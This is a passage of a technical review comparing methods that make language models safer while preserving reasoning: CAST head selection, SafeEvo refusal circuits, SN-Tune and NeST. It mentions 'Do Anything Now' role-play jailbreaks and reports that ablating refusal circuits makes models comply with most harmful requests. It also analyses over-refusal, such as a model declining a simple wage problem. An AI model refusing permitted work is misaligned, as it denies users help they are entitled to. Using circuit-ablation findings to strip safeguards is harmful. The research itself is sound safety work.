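The capability score averages MMLU, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), and 500 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. The safety score is the average share of harmful requests that the model resists in three collections: disguised requests from WildJailbreak, WildGuard, and a set of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character without rules. Higher is better for both scores. Each cell gives capability first and safety second:

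| Heads trained | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| High-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Low-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Most of the improvement over training all heads comes from training fewer of them. In Llama, a random quarter recovers 21 of the 29 points of capability lost with all heads, and the low-conflict quarter recovers 3.5 more. The added benefit of choosing by conflict is the difference between the low-conflict and random quarters:

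| Model | Capability | Safety | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +3.5 | −1.8 | +1.5 | +3.3 |
| Qwen | +2.8 | +2.9 | +12.4 | −1.7 |
| Mistral | +1.7 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

The low-conflict quarter of heads beats the random quarter on both the safety and ability averages only in Qwen. In Llama and Mistral it keeps more ability but is slightly less safe. The gain in ability is also not mainly in reasoning. In Mistral it comes from the two multiple-choice tests, and both mathematics scores are slightly lower than with random heads. In Qwen, though, the whole gain comes from GSM8K, a difference of 62 problems out of 500.

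Cai and colleagues also calculate how many points of capability each method loses for every point of safety it gains. The low-conflict quarter loses 0.19 points in Llama, 0.15 in Qwen and 0.19 in Mistral, while the random quarter loses about 0.3 in all three. This is the best evidence for CAST, because it accounts for the differences in safety and favors the low-conflict quarter in every model. However, the calculation assumes that every point of safety requires the same loss of capability. Llama's random quarter resists 94% of attacks, and the last few points before 100 may well require the largest losses.

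CAST matches or exceeds the safety of training all heads only in Llama, although Cai and colleagues make the claim more generally. Training all heads gives a higher safety score than training the low-conflict quarter by 7 points in Qwen and 8 points in Mistral. The difference is largest on the disguised WildJailbreak requests, where Mistral resists 82% after training all heads and 54% after training the low-conflict quarter. Some of the ability that CAST preserves in these two models may come from weaker safety training.

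The large losses from training all heads are unusual. When Mou and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama and Qwen models on jailbreaks, neither lost more than a point on MATH500. In Cai and colleagues' runs, Llama's MATH score fell from 44.4 to 19.2 and Qwen's from 67.4 to 26.8, although LoRA changed only the query matrices. Part of the damage that CAST avoids may therefore be specific to its training data or recipe.

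The random control meets some of the conditions for a fair test of the conflict score. It uses the same number of heads as the low-conflict selection and three seeds, though Cai and colleagues report no spread between the seeds. Every method used the same learning rate, and the control did not match the number of heads in each layer. High-conflict heads cluster in roughly layers 10 to 25, so the low-conflict quarter probably contains more heads from the first and last layers than a random quarter does. A simple rule such as "avoid the middle layers" might achieve part of the same benefit.

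### Lost reasoning steps and needless refusals

Cai and colleagues read some of the damaged models' answers to GSM8K problems to find out what went wrong, and they describe two kinds of failure.

The first is the loss of step-by-step reasoning. In one problem, Lassie Lake has 45 frogs, Lake Crystal has 20% fewer, and the model must find the total. The model trained on all heads answered only "66". The CAST model worked out that Lake Crystal has 36 frogs and added the two to get 81. In another problem, about an internet bill, the model trained on all heads gave the correct number, 80, but again without any steps, although it was prompted to show them.

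The other failure is over-refusal. When asked how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour, the model trained on all heads responded with an apology and a refusal, while the CAST model gave the correct answer, $10. Cai and colleagues offer these as examples and do not report how often each failure occurs, so it is unclear how much of the drop in GSM8K score comes from refusals and how much from missing steps.

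In Qwen, most of the loss seems better explained by missing reasoning steps than by random refusals, which would lower scores on all four tests. Training all heads lowered GSM8K from 91.0 to 24.2 and MATH from 67.4 to 26.8, but MMLU only from 68.6 to 67.8, and CommonsenseQA didn't fall at all. The MMLU and CommonsenseQA prompts ask for a single multiple-choice letter with no explanation, so a model that has stopped writing out its reasoning can still do well on them.

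Such a model may still be able to reason but do so less often. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied this in four reasoning models, which normally write a separate chain of thought before each answer. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on chemistry questions whose answers contained an explanation but no separate chain of thought. The share of responses with a complete chain of thought fell sharply, but in several settings accuracy stayed high among the responses that still had one.

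Twist and colleagues also prevented much of the decline without choosing different weights. They excluded the missing chain of thought from the training loss, so that the model was not directly rewarded for leaving it out. The parallel with Cai and colleagues' work is loose, because their models are ordinary chat models that don't mark off their reasoning. Still, if Qwen has mostly lost the habit of writing out its reasoning, changing the training examples might repair the damage with less effort than searching for the right heads. An experimenter could test whether the damage is a lost habit by writing the first step of each solution for the damaged model and counting how many problems it then solves.

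### How well conflict predicts the damage

Cai and colleagues argue that a small group of high-conflict heads causes most of the lost ability. As evidence, they report correlations between each bucket's average score and the capability lost per point of safety gained of 0.95 in Llama, 0.73 in Qwen and 0.95 in Mistral.

Each correlation rests on four points, one for each bucket. If the two quantities were unrelated and normally distributed, the chance of four points giving a correlation at least as strong as r, in either direction, would be 1 − |r|, which is 27% for Qwen and 5% for each of the others. The three correlations are more convincing together because all are positive, but they can't establish a precise relationship. In a related experiment on removing heads, Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found a correlation of −0.80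 across four models but drew no conclusion from it, partly because there were only four points.

Qwen's buckets also show no gradual trend. From highest conflict to lowest, the GSM8K scores after training are 36.2, 30.0, 29.9 and 83.8, so training either middle bucket does slightly more damage than training the top one. Training a random quarter of the heads gives 71.4, even though most of those heads come from the three low-scoring buckets. If training such heads were enough to ruin the model's mathematics, the random quarter should score much lower.

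A sudden change in the form of the answers would explain this pattern better than a gradual loss of ability. In each run, the model would either keep writing out its steps and score around 80 or stop and score around 30, and small differences between runs may decide which happens. The random score of 71.4 could then be an average of good runs and a bad one. When Cai and colleagues added gradient projection, the random quarter's score fell to 36.2 in the same model, which fits this instability.

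In Llama, they also varied the share of heads trained. One series adds heads from the lowest-conflict end and the other from the highest. Each cell gives the capability average and then the GSM8K score:

| Share of heads trained | Lowest conflict first | Highest conflict first |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 61.3 / 77.2 | 56.0 / 68.8 |
| 50% | 57.9 / 68.0 | 54.8 / 70.6 |
| 75% | 56.0 / 61.8 | 57.8 / 73.2 |
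| 100% | 36.8 / 20.8 | 36.8 / 20.8 |

Both columns fall steeply at the end, even though the last heads added in the right-hand column are the low-conflict quarter that CAST recommends training. If a few high-conflict heads did most of the damage, only the left-hand column should fall this way, and the right-hand column should start near its lowest point. At 75%, the right-hand series, which includes the high-conflict heads and leaves out the low-conflict ones, has the higher capability average and scores 11 points better on GSM8K. Safety is almost the same, at 94.7 and 95.1. In this model, the collapse seems to depend more on training nearly all the heads at once than on training particular ones.

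The average gradients show little sign of severe conflict either. O averages 0.48 over Llama's heads, a cosine of about +0.04, and is also close to 0.5 in the other two models. The safety and MMLU gradients are nearly at right angles in a typical head. Even in the quarter of Llama's heads with the most opposed gradients, the average cosine is only −0.26. These averages weight all heads equally, regardless of gradient size, so they don't rule out strong conflict in a few influential heads.

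Cai and colleagues also tried each half of the score on its own. Here is what happened when they trained the lowest quarter by each measure, again with capability first and safety second:

| Lowest quarter by | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, the full score | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| O, gradients only | 60.5 / 94.5 | 73.8 / 76.3 | 33.1 / 68.0 |
| S, switching off only | 60.2 / 94.1 | 53.6 / 80.1 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

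They conclude that both halves of the score are necessary because C correlates most consistently with the damage across buckets. But the gradients alone are nearly as good for choosing which heads to train. In Mistral they do better on both averages, and in Llama they score almost two points higher on safety and less than a point lower on capability. In Qwen, however, using the full score makes the model 5 points safer at nearly the same capability. Mistral's results for C and S agree to within 0.01 on every test, which would be surprising for two different rankings of 1,024 heads.

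The difference matters because S takes most of the computing time. With 100 examples, Cai and colleagues need about a minute per head to measure the change in refusals, because the model has to generate its answers. That comes to about 17 hours for Llama's 1,024 heads on one H800, a data-centre graphics processor. The gradients for all heads come from the same passes through the model and take far less time. Cai and colleagues describe the total time as acceptable because each model needs scoring only once, whereas a search through random masks would need repeated training runs.

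### When the ability to be preserved is mathematics

Heads that look safe to train on a knowledge test such as MMLU may not be safe for reasoning. Cai and colleagues therefore recomputed the scores with 100 GSM8K questions in place of MMLU. They also tried 100 MMLU questions, to see whether a smaller sample was enough. The table gives GSM8K accuracy after training each bucket, with the examples used for scoring at the top:

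| Bucket trained | Llama, 500 MMLU | Llama, 100 MMLU | Llama, 100 GSM8K | Qwen, 500 MMLU | Qwen, 100 MMLU | Qwen, 100 GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest conflict | 68.8 | 66.0 | 70.2 | 36.2 | 86.8 | 75.4 |
| Second | 69.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 30.0 | 58.8 | 86.6 |
| Third | 74.3 | 73.8 | 83.4 | 29.9 | 80.8 | 44.6 |
| Lowest conflict | 77.2 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 83.8 | 80.4 | 80.2 |

With the MMLU scores, Llama's accuracy rises steadily as conflict falls, as the method predicts, and the smaller sample gives the same order as the larger one. With GSM8K questions, which are examples of the ability the method should preserve, the lowest-conflict bucket is the worst of the four. The method recommends this bucket, but it scores 63.4, compared with 83.4 for the next bucket and 75.7 for the random quarter.

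Cai and colleagues call this an inverted U, since the best results now come from a middle bucket. They attribute it to the way S measures importance. Solving a word problem takes many steps, and several heads may be able to do the same job. Switching off one of them hardly changes accuracy, so that head counts as unimportant under S. Fine-tuning then modifies many such heads at once, and the reasoning breaks. On this account, the lowest-conflict bucket contains many reasoning heads that were wrongly measured as unimportant.

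There is independent evidence that models compensate in this way. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switch off one layer of attention heads, a later layer appears to take over its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual heads, though the compensation is imperfect and varies from head to head. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), switching off 128 of a reasoning model's 1,920 heads made no significant difference to its accuracy on MATH problems, and switching off 256 made only a small difference. Switching off 512 reduced accuracy steeply, to 28% for heads that the researchers had linked to reasoning and 37% for randomly chosen other heads.

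Mishra found a similar result on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Cai and colleagues used. When heads were removed in order, starting with the least important, GSM8K accuracy halved only after 118 of the 784 were gone. But Mishra also reports a case, without a control, in which removing a single head from a model cut GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%. Switching off one head at a time can therefore identify a few indispensable heads. It is much less suited to ranking the many replaceable ones, which would make up most of a selection containing a quarter of all heads.

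Redundancy doesn't explain Qwen's results well. With GSM8K scoring, its accuracy across the four buckets is 75.4, 86.6, 44.6 and 80.2, which is not an inverted U. If unrecognised reasoning heads collect in the lowest-conflict bucket, training that bucket should reduce accuracy most, but training the third bucket does. The MMLU results are just as erratic. Cutting the sample from 500 questions to 100 raised the high-conflict bucket's GSM8K accuracy from 36.2 to 86.8, the best of the four. With the smaller sample, training the high-conflict heads left Qwen about 9 points safer than training the low-conflict ones (84.6 against 75.8), with a loss of less than a point in average capability.

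Cai and colleagues consider the smaller sample sufficient because the low-conflict bucket still has the highest capability average in both models. For Qwen, the ranking seems at least as likely to be unstable as stable. With 100 questions, accuracy can change only in steps of one percentage point, so most of the 784 heads must tie or differ by a question or two. Their order therefore depends heavily on which questions are in the sample.

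How researchers measure a head's importance on a reasoning task can also matter a great deal. When Mishra scored heads by how much removing them lowered the model's confidence in the final answer, the scores were nearly useless, because the chain of thought had already stated the answer and the model only had to copy it. Removing heads by these scores left two models with 1.5 billion weights 28 and 32 points less accurate than removing them by scores computed on the reasoning text. In the two models with 7 billion weights, Mishra drew no firm conclusion because the difference varied too much between samples of scoring examples, with a standard deviation of 17.5 to 20.5 points. These experiments removed heads and did no fine-tuning, but they give reason not to trust a single ranking from one sample.

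### Random heads in other experiments

All three models became much safer whichever heads Cai and colleagues trained. Training even the high-conflict quarter raised the safety average by 20 to 25 points. This agrees with the general finding that small random subsets can learn new behaviour, but the choice of heads matters more in at least one other method, *Soteria*, which makes models safer in many languages by changing only the heads it identifies as responsible for harmful answers. When *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) replaced these with random heads, the share of harmful answers on one test in widely spoken languages fell from 0.24 to 0.21 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.32 in a Llama model. Changing the heads that Soteria identified reduced it much further.

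Shi and colleagues tested head selection in reinforcement learning. They ranked all of a model's heads by the size of their gradient on the new task and trained the top half. For comparison, they also trained a random half of the heads in each layer. The top half could be spread unevenly across layers, so the comparison also tests the choice of layer. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B rose from 42.4% to 56.9% with the largest-gradient half, 53.3% with a random half and 50.8% with the smallest-gradient half. Heads with larger gradients usually learned faster, but their advantage over random heads was small. In the other model, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the random half scored higher, at 38.6% compared with 36.7%.

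Their theory suggests protecting old abilities differently from CAST. When a model learns task B after task A, the loss on A can't change faster than the product of the two gradients' sizes on the trained heads. This holds at any angle between the gradients, since the cosine is never larger than 1. The best heads to train for task B are therefore those with a large gradient on B and a small one on A. CAST uses only the angle and ignores these sizes. An experimenter could combine the two by ranking heads by the dot product of the gradients, which depends on both angle and size.

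Shi and colleagues then trained separate sets of heads on successive tasks. In one arrangement, they used the heads with the largest gradients for mathematics and the rest for coding. The models generally forgot less of the first task than when every attention head was trained on both, but they learned the second task somewhat less well when the first was assigned the best heads. When the researchers later reset the first task's heads to their original values, performance on that task dropped sharply and performance on the second hardly changed, so the two skills depended largely on different heads. The main comparisons were with training all attention heads or the whole model, so they don't show whether dividing the heads at random would have protected the first task equally well.

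## Training only the neurons that already produce refusals

Cai and colleagues looked for attention heads that safety training can change without much harm to other abilities. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, instead found the MLP neurons that already produce refusals and trained only those. They use *refusal circuit* to mean a set of neurons that can produce refusals by itself, and call their training method Safety Circuit Alignment.

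They extract the circuit before doing any safety training themselves. Two of their three models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, were trained only to predict text but already refuse 48% and 35% of a set of harmful requests. The third, a Mistral-7B chat model, refuses 16%.

### Learning the mask

Yu and colleagues count each row of the gate, up and down projections as a separate neuron. Llama-3-8B has 32,768 such rows in each layer (14,336 each in the gate and up projections and 4,096 in the down projection) and about 1.05 million in the whole model.

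The model's weights stay frozen while the search runs. Each row has a score q, and training changes only these scores:

1. Switch on every row whose score is above 0 and switch off the others.
2. Give this reduced model a harmful request and compute its loss on a refusal.
3. Reverse all the switches, give the complementary model the same request and compute its loss on a harmful answer.
4. Add a penalty that grows with the number of selected rows.
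5. Adjust the scores to lower the total.

The total loss is

L = L_refuse(selected rows) + L_comply(all other rows) + 0.05 · Σ mean σ(q)

where the sum runs over the MLP matrices and the mean runs over the rows of each one. The first term makes the selected rows sufficient for refusal. The second makes them necessary, because the rest of the model has to comply without them. It also rules out the trivial solution of selecting every row. The penalty removes rows that contribute to neither goal.

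A switch that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. Yu and colleagues therefore use a *straight-through estimator*, which runs the model with each switch set to exactly 0 or 1 but computes gradients as if the switch were the smooth function σ(q).

The search uses 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and stops after 50 updates. Yu and colleagues then keep a set number of the highest-scoring rows. The lowest score they keep is about 0.5, well above the threshold of 0 used in training, so the penalty alone probably didn't determine the circuit's size. They report that the circuits contain 0.74% to 0.80% of the neurons, but the Llama circuit has 10,376 rows, which is closer to 1% by a direct count.

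### Testing the circuits

The models refused every test request when all MLP rows outside the circuit were switched off, and refused none when only the circuit was switched off.

The first result is limited because the test had only 50 requests, all of them harmful. A damaged model that refused everything would also score 100%. The search uses no harmless requests, so it does not train the selected rows to respond differently to them.

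The removal test is stronger because it has a random control. Yu and colleagues switched off an equal number of random rows in each matrix and measured attack success on 159 HarmBench requests:

| Model | Intact | Circuit off | Random rows off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.4 | 91.2 | 49.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.7 | 88.7 | 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B chat | 42.1 | 88.1 | 35.2 |

Removing the circuit made Llama and Mistral more harmful, while removing random rows did not. In Qwen, removing random rows nearly doubled attack success, so some of the effect of removing the circuit may come from general damage to the model. The random-row control used a single random draw for each model.

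Passing a random control still doesn't prove that neurons carry information about harm. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, with no sign that they carried information specific to each question.

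Yu and colleagues switched neurons off only by setting them to zero. A better test would be to set the circuit to the values it takes on harmless requests and check whether the model stops refusing harmful ones.

They also didn't measure mathematics or knowledge after removing a circuit. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper with the same first author, measured both after using a similar search to remove 3% of the attention heads and 0.8% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attack success rose from 0.8% to 96.9%, while scores fell by 2.9 points on GSM8K (mathematics) and 5.5 points on MMLU (knowledge). The parts needed for refusal therefore partly overlapped with those needed for other tasks.

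### Restricting the update to selected rows

Safety Circuit Alignment combines the learned mask with LoRA:

W′ = W + MBA

M is a square matrix with the mask's zeros and ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. LoRA's usual factor α/r is absent because both α and r are 16. Multiplying by M on the left multiplies each row of BA by that row's entry in the mask. If mᵢ is the mask's entry for row i and bᵢ is row i of B, then

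row i of W′ = row i of W + mᵢ bᵢ A

The row receives an ordinary LoRA correction when mᵢ is 1 and stays unchanged when mᵢ is 0, so the update is sparse and low-rank. All attention matrices stay frozen.

As with LoRA on selected heads, the mask restricts B but not the shared matrix A. Yu and colleagues report 28.3 million trained parameters for Llama, including the rows of B that the mask blocks. About 11.7 million of them can affect the model, and nearly all of those are in A.

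### Results in three models

For SFT, Yu and colleagues trained the models on refusals of harmful requests. For DPO, they used pairs of safe and harmful answers. They compared the circuit with three alternatives:

- LoRA on all attention and MLP matrices. They sometimes call this "full-LoRA" or "Full-SFT", but no run changed every weight.
- The same masked LoRA on an equal number of random MLP rows.
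- SN-Tune, a safety-neuron method that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*. This comparison covers SFT only.

Each cell gives the attack success rate on HarmBench first and GSM8K accuracy second:

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 / 50.3 | 34.0 / 83.1 | 39.6 / 33.4 |
| SFT, LoRA | 17.0 / 45.8 | 0.6 / 80.5 | 0.6 / 30.6 |
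| SFT, random rows | 18.9 / 49.1 | 20.8 / 84.1 | 9.4 / 31.0 |
| SFT, SN-Tune | 0.0 / 31.5 | 4.4 / 70.4 | 5.0 / 28.8 |
| SFT, refusal circuit | 5.7 / 48.9 | 6.9 / 83.2 | 2.5 / 32.7 |
| DPO, LoRA | 17.0 / 49.5 | 0.0 / 86.8 | 16.4 / 34.8 |
| DPO, random rows | 6.9 / 48.0 | 0.0 / 82.9 | 37.7 / 34.1 |
| DPO, refusal circuit | 0.6 / 49.0 | 0.0 / 81.7 | 7.5 / 33.5 |

Training random rows preserved GSM8K accuracy as well as training the circuit did. Training the circuit gave a higher score in two of the six comparisons and a lower score in four, and the average difference was 0.03 points. A single GSM8K score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the individual differences could also be noise.

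Attack success was 6 to 30 points lower after training the circuit than after training random rows in five of the six comparisons, and it was zero with both methods in the sixth. Both methods preserved reasoning, so choosing the right rows mainly improved safety, which is still a better trade-off. Training random rows harder to reach the same safety might have reduced reasoning more, but Yu and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

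According to their abstract, the method retains 99.58% of the models' original capabilities. This figure matches the average of the GSM8K, MMLU and HellaSwag (a test of choosing a plausible continuation) scores, each divided by the model's score before fine-tuning. The same calculation gives 99.4% for random rows and 99.5% for ordinary LoRA. LoRA's average is high partly because it raised HellaSwag scores, which hides its losses on GSM8K under SFT.

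Under DPO, LoRA caused hardly any reasoning loss. It had the highest GSM8K score in all three models, and in Qwen and Mistral it scored higher than the untrained model. The evidence that restricting the update protects reasoning therefore comes from the SFT runs, where LoRA lost between 2.6 and 4.6 points. Even there, the restricted runs differ from LoRA in two ways, because they train only some MLP rows and also freeze the attention matrices, which LoRA trained. A run with LoRA on every MLP row would show how much of the benefit comes from freezing attention.

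Some of the drop in GSM8K scores may come from models refusing to answer the math problems. After SFT, Llama refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest requests with the circuit, 2.8% with random rows, 18.8% with LoRA and 86.4% with SN-Tune. The methods with the most refusals also lost the most on GSM8K. Over-refusal doesn't always extend to mathematics, though. After DPO with LoRA, Qwen refused 34.8% of the harmless requests, but its GSM8K score rose by almost four points.

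GSM8K is also the only test here that requires several steps of reasoning, and none of the models is a reasoning model. The prompts included five worked examples, which encourage a model to write out its steps. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether this training preserves long chains of thought, where Huang and colleagues found the largest losses.

### How reliable the advantage over random rows is

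Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with four training seeds. Average attack success on HarmBench, with the standard deviation between seeds, was as follows:

| Model | Refusal circuit | Random rows |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5.5 ± 3.3 | 20.3 ± 6.0 |
| Qwen | 11.3 ± 5.5 | 19.8 ± 3.4 |
| Mistral | 5.3 ± 2.4 | 12.6 ± 7.0 |

The circuit's averages in Qwen and Mistral are worse than the 6.9 and 2.5 from the single runs in the main table. Yu and colleagues report confidence intervals that exclude zero for all three models, but they calculated them by resampling the test requests, which leaves out most of the variation between training runs. When standard errors are calculated from the variation between seeds, the advantage is more than four standard errors in Llama, about 2.6 in Qwen and just under two in Mistral.

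Llama provides further evidence. Even the least safe circuit run had a lower attack success rate (8.8%) than the safest of 18 random runs (11.3%). Chance is very unlikely to explain that difference.

This random control is better than most. It has the same number of rows as the circuit and was run with several seeds. The paper also calls it "width-matched", which in the removal test meant an equal number of rows in every matrix. However, Yu and colleagues don't report a separate search for its learning rate, and random masks often need a higher rate than informed ones. With DPO, the random rows in Mistral barely learned anything, and attack success fell only from 39.6% to 37.7%. Mistral's learning rate for DPO was half that of the other two models.

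The Llama circuit's SFT run also had a larger batch size than the LoRA and random-row runs (16 rather than 4), so it took about a quarter as many steps over the same number of passes through the data. Yu and colleagues also chose a checkpoint from after the run's progress had levelled off. Fewer steps could help to preserve reasoning, so Llama's 48.9 on GSM8K may slightly overstate the benefit of training only the circuit.

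### Harmful requests that the circuit misses

HarmBench makes the circuit look safer than XSTest does. XSTest's second part has 200 harmful requests worded to resemble its harmless ones. In this table, each cell gives the share of harmful requests answered and then the share of harmless requests refused, so lower is better for both:

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 / 0.8 | 61.5 / 5.2 | 66.0 / 0.8 |
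| SFT, LoRA | 50.5 / 18.8 | 30.5 / 28.4 | 40.0 / 7.6 |
| SFT, refusal circuit | 62.0 / 1.6 | 47.5 / 6.8 | 51.0 / 5.6 |
| DPO, LoRA | 53.0 / 2.8 | 1.0 / 34.8 | 26.5 / 4.8 |
| DPO, refusal circuit | 48.5 / 3.2 | 36.0 / 17.6 | 21.5 / 5.6 |

Models trained with the circuit method answered more of XSTest's harmful requests than models trained with LoRA in four of the six settings. In Llama under SFT, training the circuit cut attack success on HarmBench from 50.3% to 5.7% but hardly changed how often the model refused XSTest's harmful requests. It still answered 62.0% of them, five fewer out of 200 than before training.

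When LoRA refused more harmful requests than the circuit did, it often refused many more harmless ones too. In Llama under SFT, it refused 11.5 points more of the harmful requests and 17.2 points more of the harmless ones. In Mistral under SFT, LoRA's tradeoff was much better, as it refused 11 points more of the harmful requests and only 2 points more of the harmless ones. Under DPO, the circuit was clearly better in both models, refusing about 5 points more of the harmful requests than LoRA and less than one point more of the harmless ones.

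Training the circuit with SFT therefore produces low over-refusal partly because the model refuses fewer XSTest-like requests of every kind, including harmful ones. Yu and colleagues don't report results from training random rows on the harmful half of XSTest, so it is unclear whether the circuit's safety advantage over random rows holds for those requests.

### More than one refusal circuit

When Yu and colleagues repeated the search independently on the same saved version of a model, the circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.26. This is the number of rows in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 10,000 rows with that similarity share about 4,100 rows, while two random sets of the same size from Llama's 1.05 million rows would share about 100. The search therefore favours certain rows, but well over half of each circuit differs from one run to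 the next.

Other circuit research has found the same thing. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes small networks in which several circuits each reproduce the same behaviour without error. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models. The circuits differed in their connections but performed the same computation. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

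Yu and colleagues also tracked the refusal circuit through safety training, starting each search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%, and the original circuit overlapped with later ones by about 60%. They interpret this as gradual drift and suggest that it could cause the safety tax, because changes to refusal circuits extend to weights that other abilities need.

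The evidence for drift is weak. Two independent searches on one unchanged model overlap less than two linked searches on different checkpoints, so the high overlaps come largely from where each search started. Some of the decline could also be noise that builds up from search to search. Yu and colleagues also did not measure whether more drift is associated with a larger drop in GSM8K scores.

The 26% overlap also makes it harder to explain why training the circuit works. If a second circuit with mostly different rows makes the model equally safe, there is no single set of refusal neurons, and the method works by selecting some of a larger number of useful rows. The four-seed comparison doesn't test this because its runs differ only in the training seed. An experimenter could test it by extracting several circuits, training each one separately and then training only the rows they share. *Can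 LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) suggests that the overlap between such regions also depends on the data used to find them, which raises the question of whether safety can be located in particular parameters at all.

### SN-Tune in its own experiments

SN-Tune looks much worse in *SafeEvo* than in the paper that introduced it. Zhao and colleagues define a neuron as one row or column of any matrix, including the attention matrices. They switch off one neuron at a time, or estimate the effect of doing so, and measure how far the layer's output moves:

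importance = ‖h without the neuron − h‖

A safety neuron is one whose importance exceeds a threshold on all of 200 sampled harmful requests. These neurons make up about 0.5% of the parameters. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, 77% of them are in the attention blocks, where *SafeEvo* didn't search.

The method then trains only these neurons, on 50 refusals, in a single pass at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average attack success fell from 65.5% to 2.0% and the GSM8K score rose from 63.2 to 69.6. The arithmetic gain is surprising after so little training on refusals. Zhao and colleagues used random neurons as a control when they switched neurons off, but not when they trained them, so their results don't show whether the choice of neurons preserved the GSM8K score.

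With more training, Llama-2-7B lost its general ability, even though more than 99% of its weights were frozen. Its score fell from about 30 before training to 6.8 after three passes at a tenth of the usual learning rate, and to zero after ten passes.

*SafeEvo* ran SN-Tune for 16 passes over roughly 5,000 refusals at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. It trained the neurons through LoRA, which needs a higher rate, but the settings were still far from those Zhao and colleagues recommend. The drop to 31.5 on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence against SN-Tune with the recommended settings.

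The run is still evidence that a bad choice of neurons can damage reasoning much more than a random one, even though training the circuit preserved no more reasoning than training random rows. The run changed 11,219 rows and columns in Llama, about as many as the circuit's 10,376 rows, and most of its other settings were similar. Yet Llama lost 18.8 points on GSM8K, compared with less than 1.5 points after training either the circuit or the random rows.

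The selection rule may explain this. SN-Tune picks neurons that matter for every harmful request, but doesn't check whether they matter equally for harmless ones. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on Wikipedia text, some of the same neurons turned up. They then made a version of SN-Tune that trains only the safety neurons outside this overlap, but too few were left to keep a model fully safe when it was later trained on GSM8K. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), which found neurons a different way, also reports a large overlap between safety and helpfulness neurons, and suggests it as a possible cause of the tax.

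### NeST

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, do compare harmful requests with harmless ones. They record how strongly each gate and up neuron responds to a prompt and train a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Neurons with unusually large positive weights in the classifier count as safety neurons. The method then groups neurons that respond to similar prompts and trains one correction for each group:

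wᵢ′ = wᵢ + u_c(i)

Here wᵢ is the weight vector of neuron i, c(i) is its group, and u is the correction that all neurons in the group receive. Neurons outside the selection don't change. Sharing corrections cuts the number of trained parameters to about 0.4 million, compared with 5.3 million when each neuron has its own correction.

In *NeST*, Behrouzi and colleagues trained ten text models on plain harmful requests paired with refusals and an equal number of harmless questions paired with helpful answers. They then tested the models on 1,000 jailbreaks. Average attack success fell from 44.5% to 1.1%, almost the same as the 1.0% after full fine-tuning. Rank-1 LoRA on the MLP matrices lowered it to 7.6%, while their version of SN-Tune raised it to 50.4%. SN-Tune therefore produced too few refusals in this rerun, whereas it produced too many in the *SafeEvo* rerun.

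NeST lowered average GSM8K accuracy only slightly, from 61.2 to 60.3, but MMLU fell from 60.9 to 57.2 and ARC, a set of school science questions, fell from 74.0 to 69.1. Behrouzi and colleagues don't report these scores for full fine-tuning or LoRA, so we can't tell how much more ability NeST preserved than those methods, if any. The harmless half of the training data came from Natural Reasoning, a collection of reasoning questions, and training on them could have protected GSM8K accuracy regardless of which neurons were trained. The 0.9% over-refusal rate was also measured on Natural Reasoning, which is a much easier test than XSTest.

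NeST's search for neurons is more repeatable than *SafeEvo*'s. With different random seeds, the sets it selected had an average Jaccard similarity of 76.8%. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes doubting a claim to have located a behaviour if repeating the search on resampled data gives an overlap below 70%. NeST's average is above that threshold, though four of the ten models fall below it, and *SafeEvo*'s 26% is far below. But changing the seed of a linear classifier is a milder test than resampling its data.

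A search that gives consistent results can still select the wrong neurons. Requests for help with crimes differ from reasoning questions in subject, length and style, not just harmfulness, and the classifier can use any of these differences. Behrouzi and colleagues didn't train a random set of neurons with the same data and grouping for comparison. In *SafeEvo*, random rows preserved GSM8K performance as well as the chosen rows did, so NeST's small loss on that test isn't evidence that it found the right neurons.

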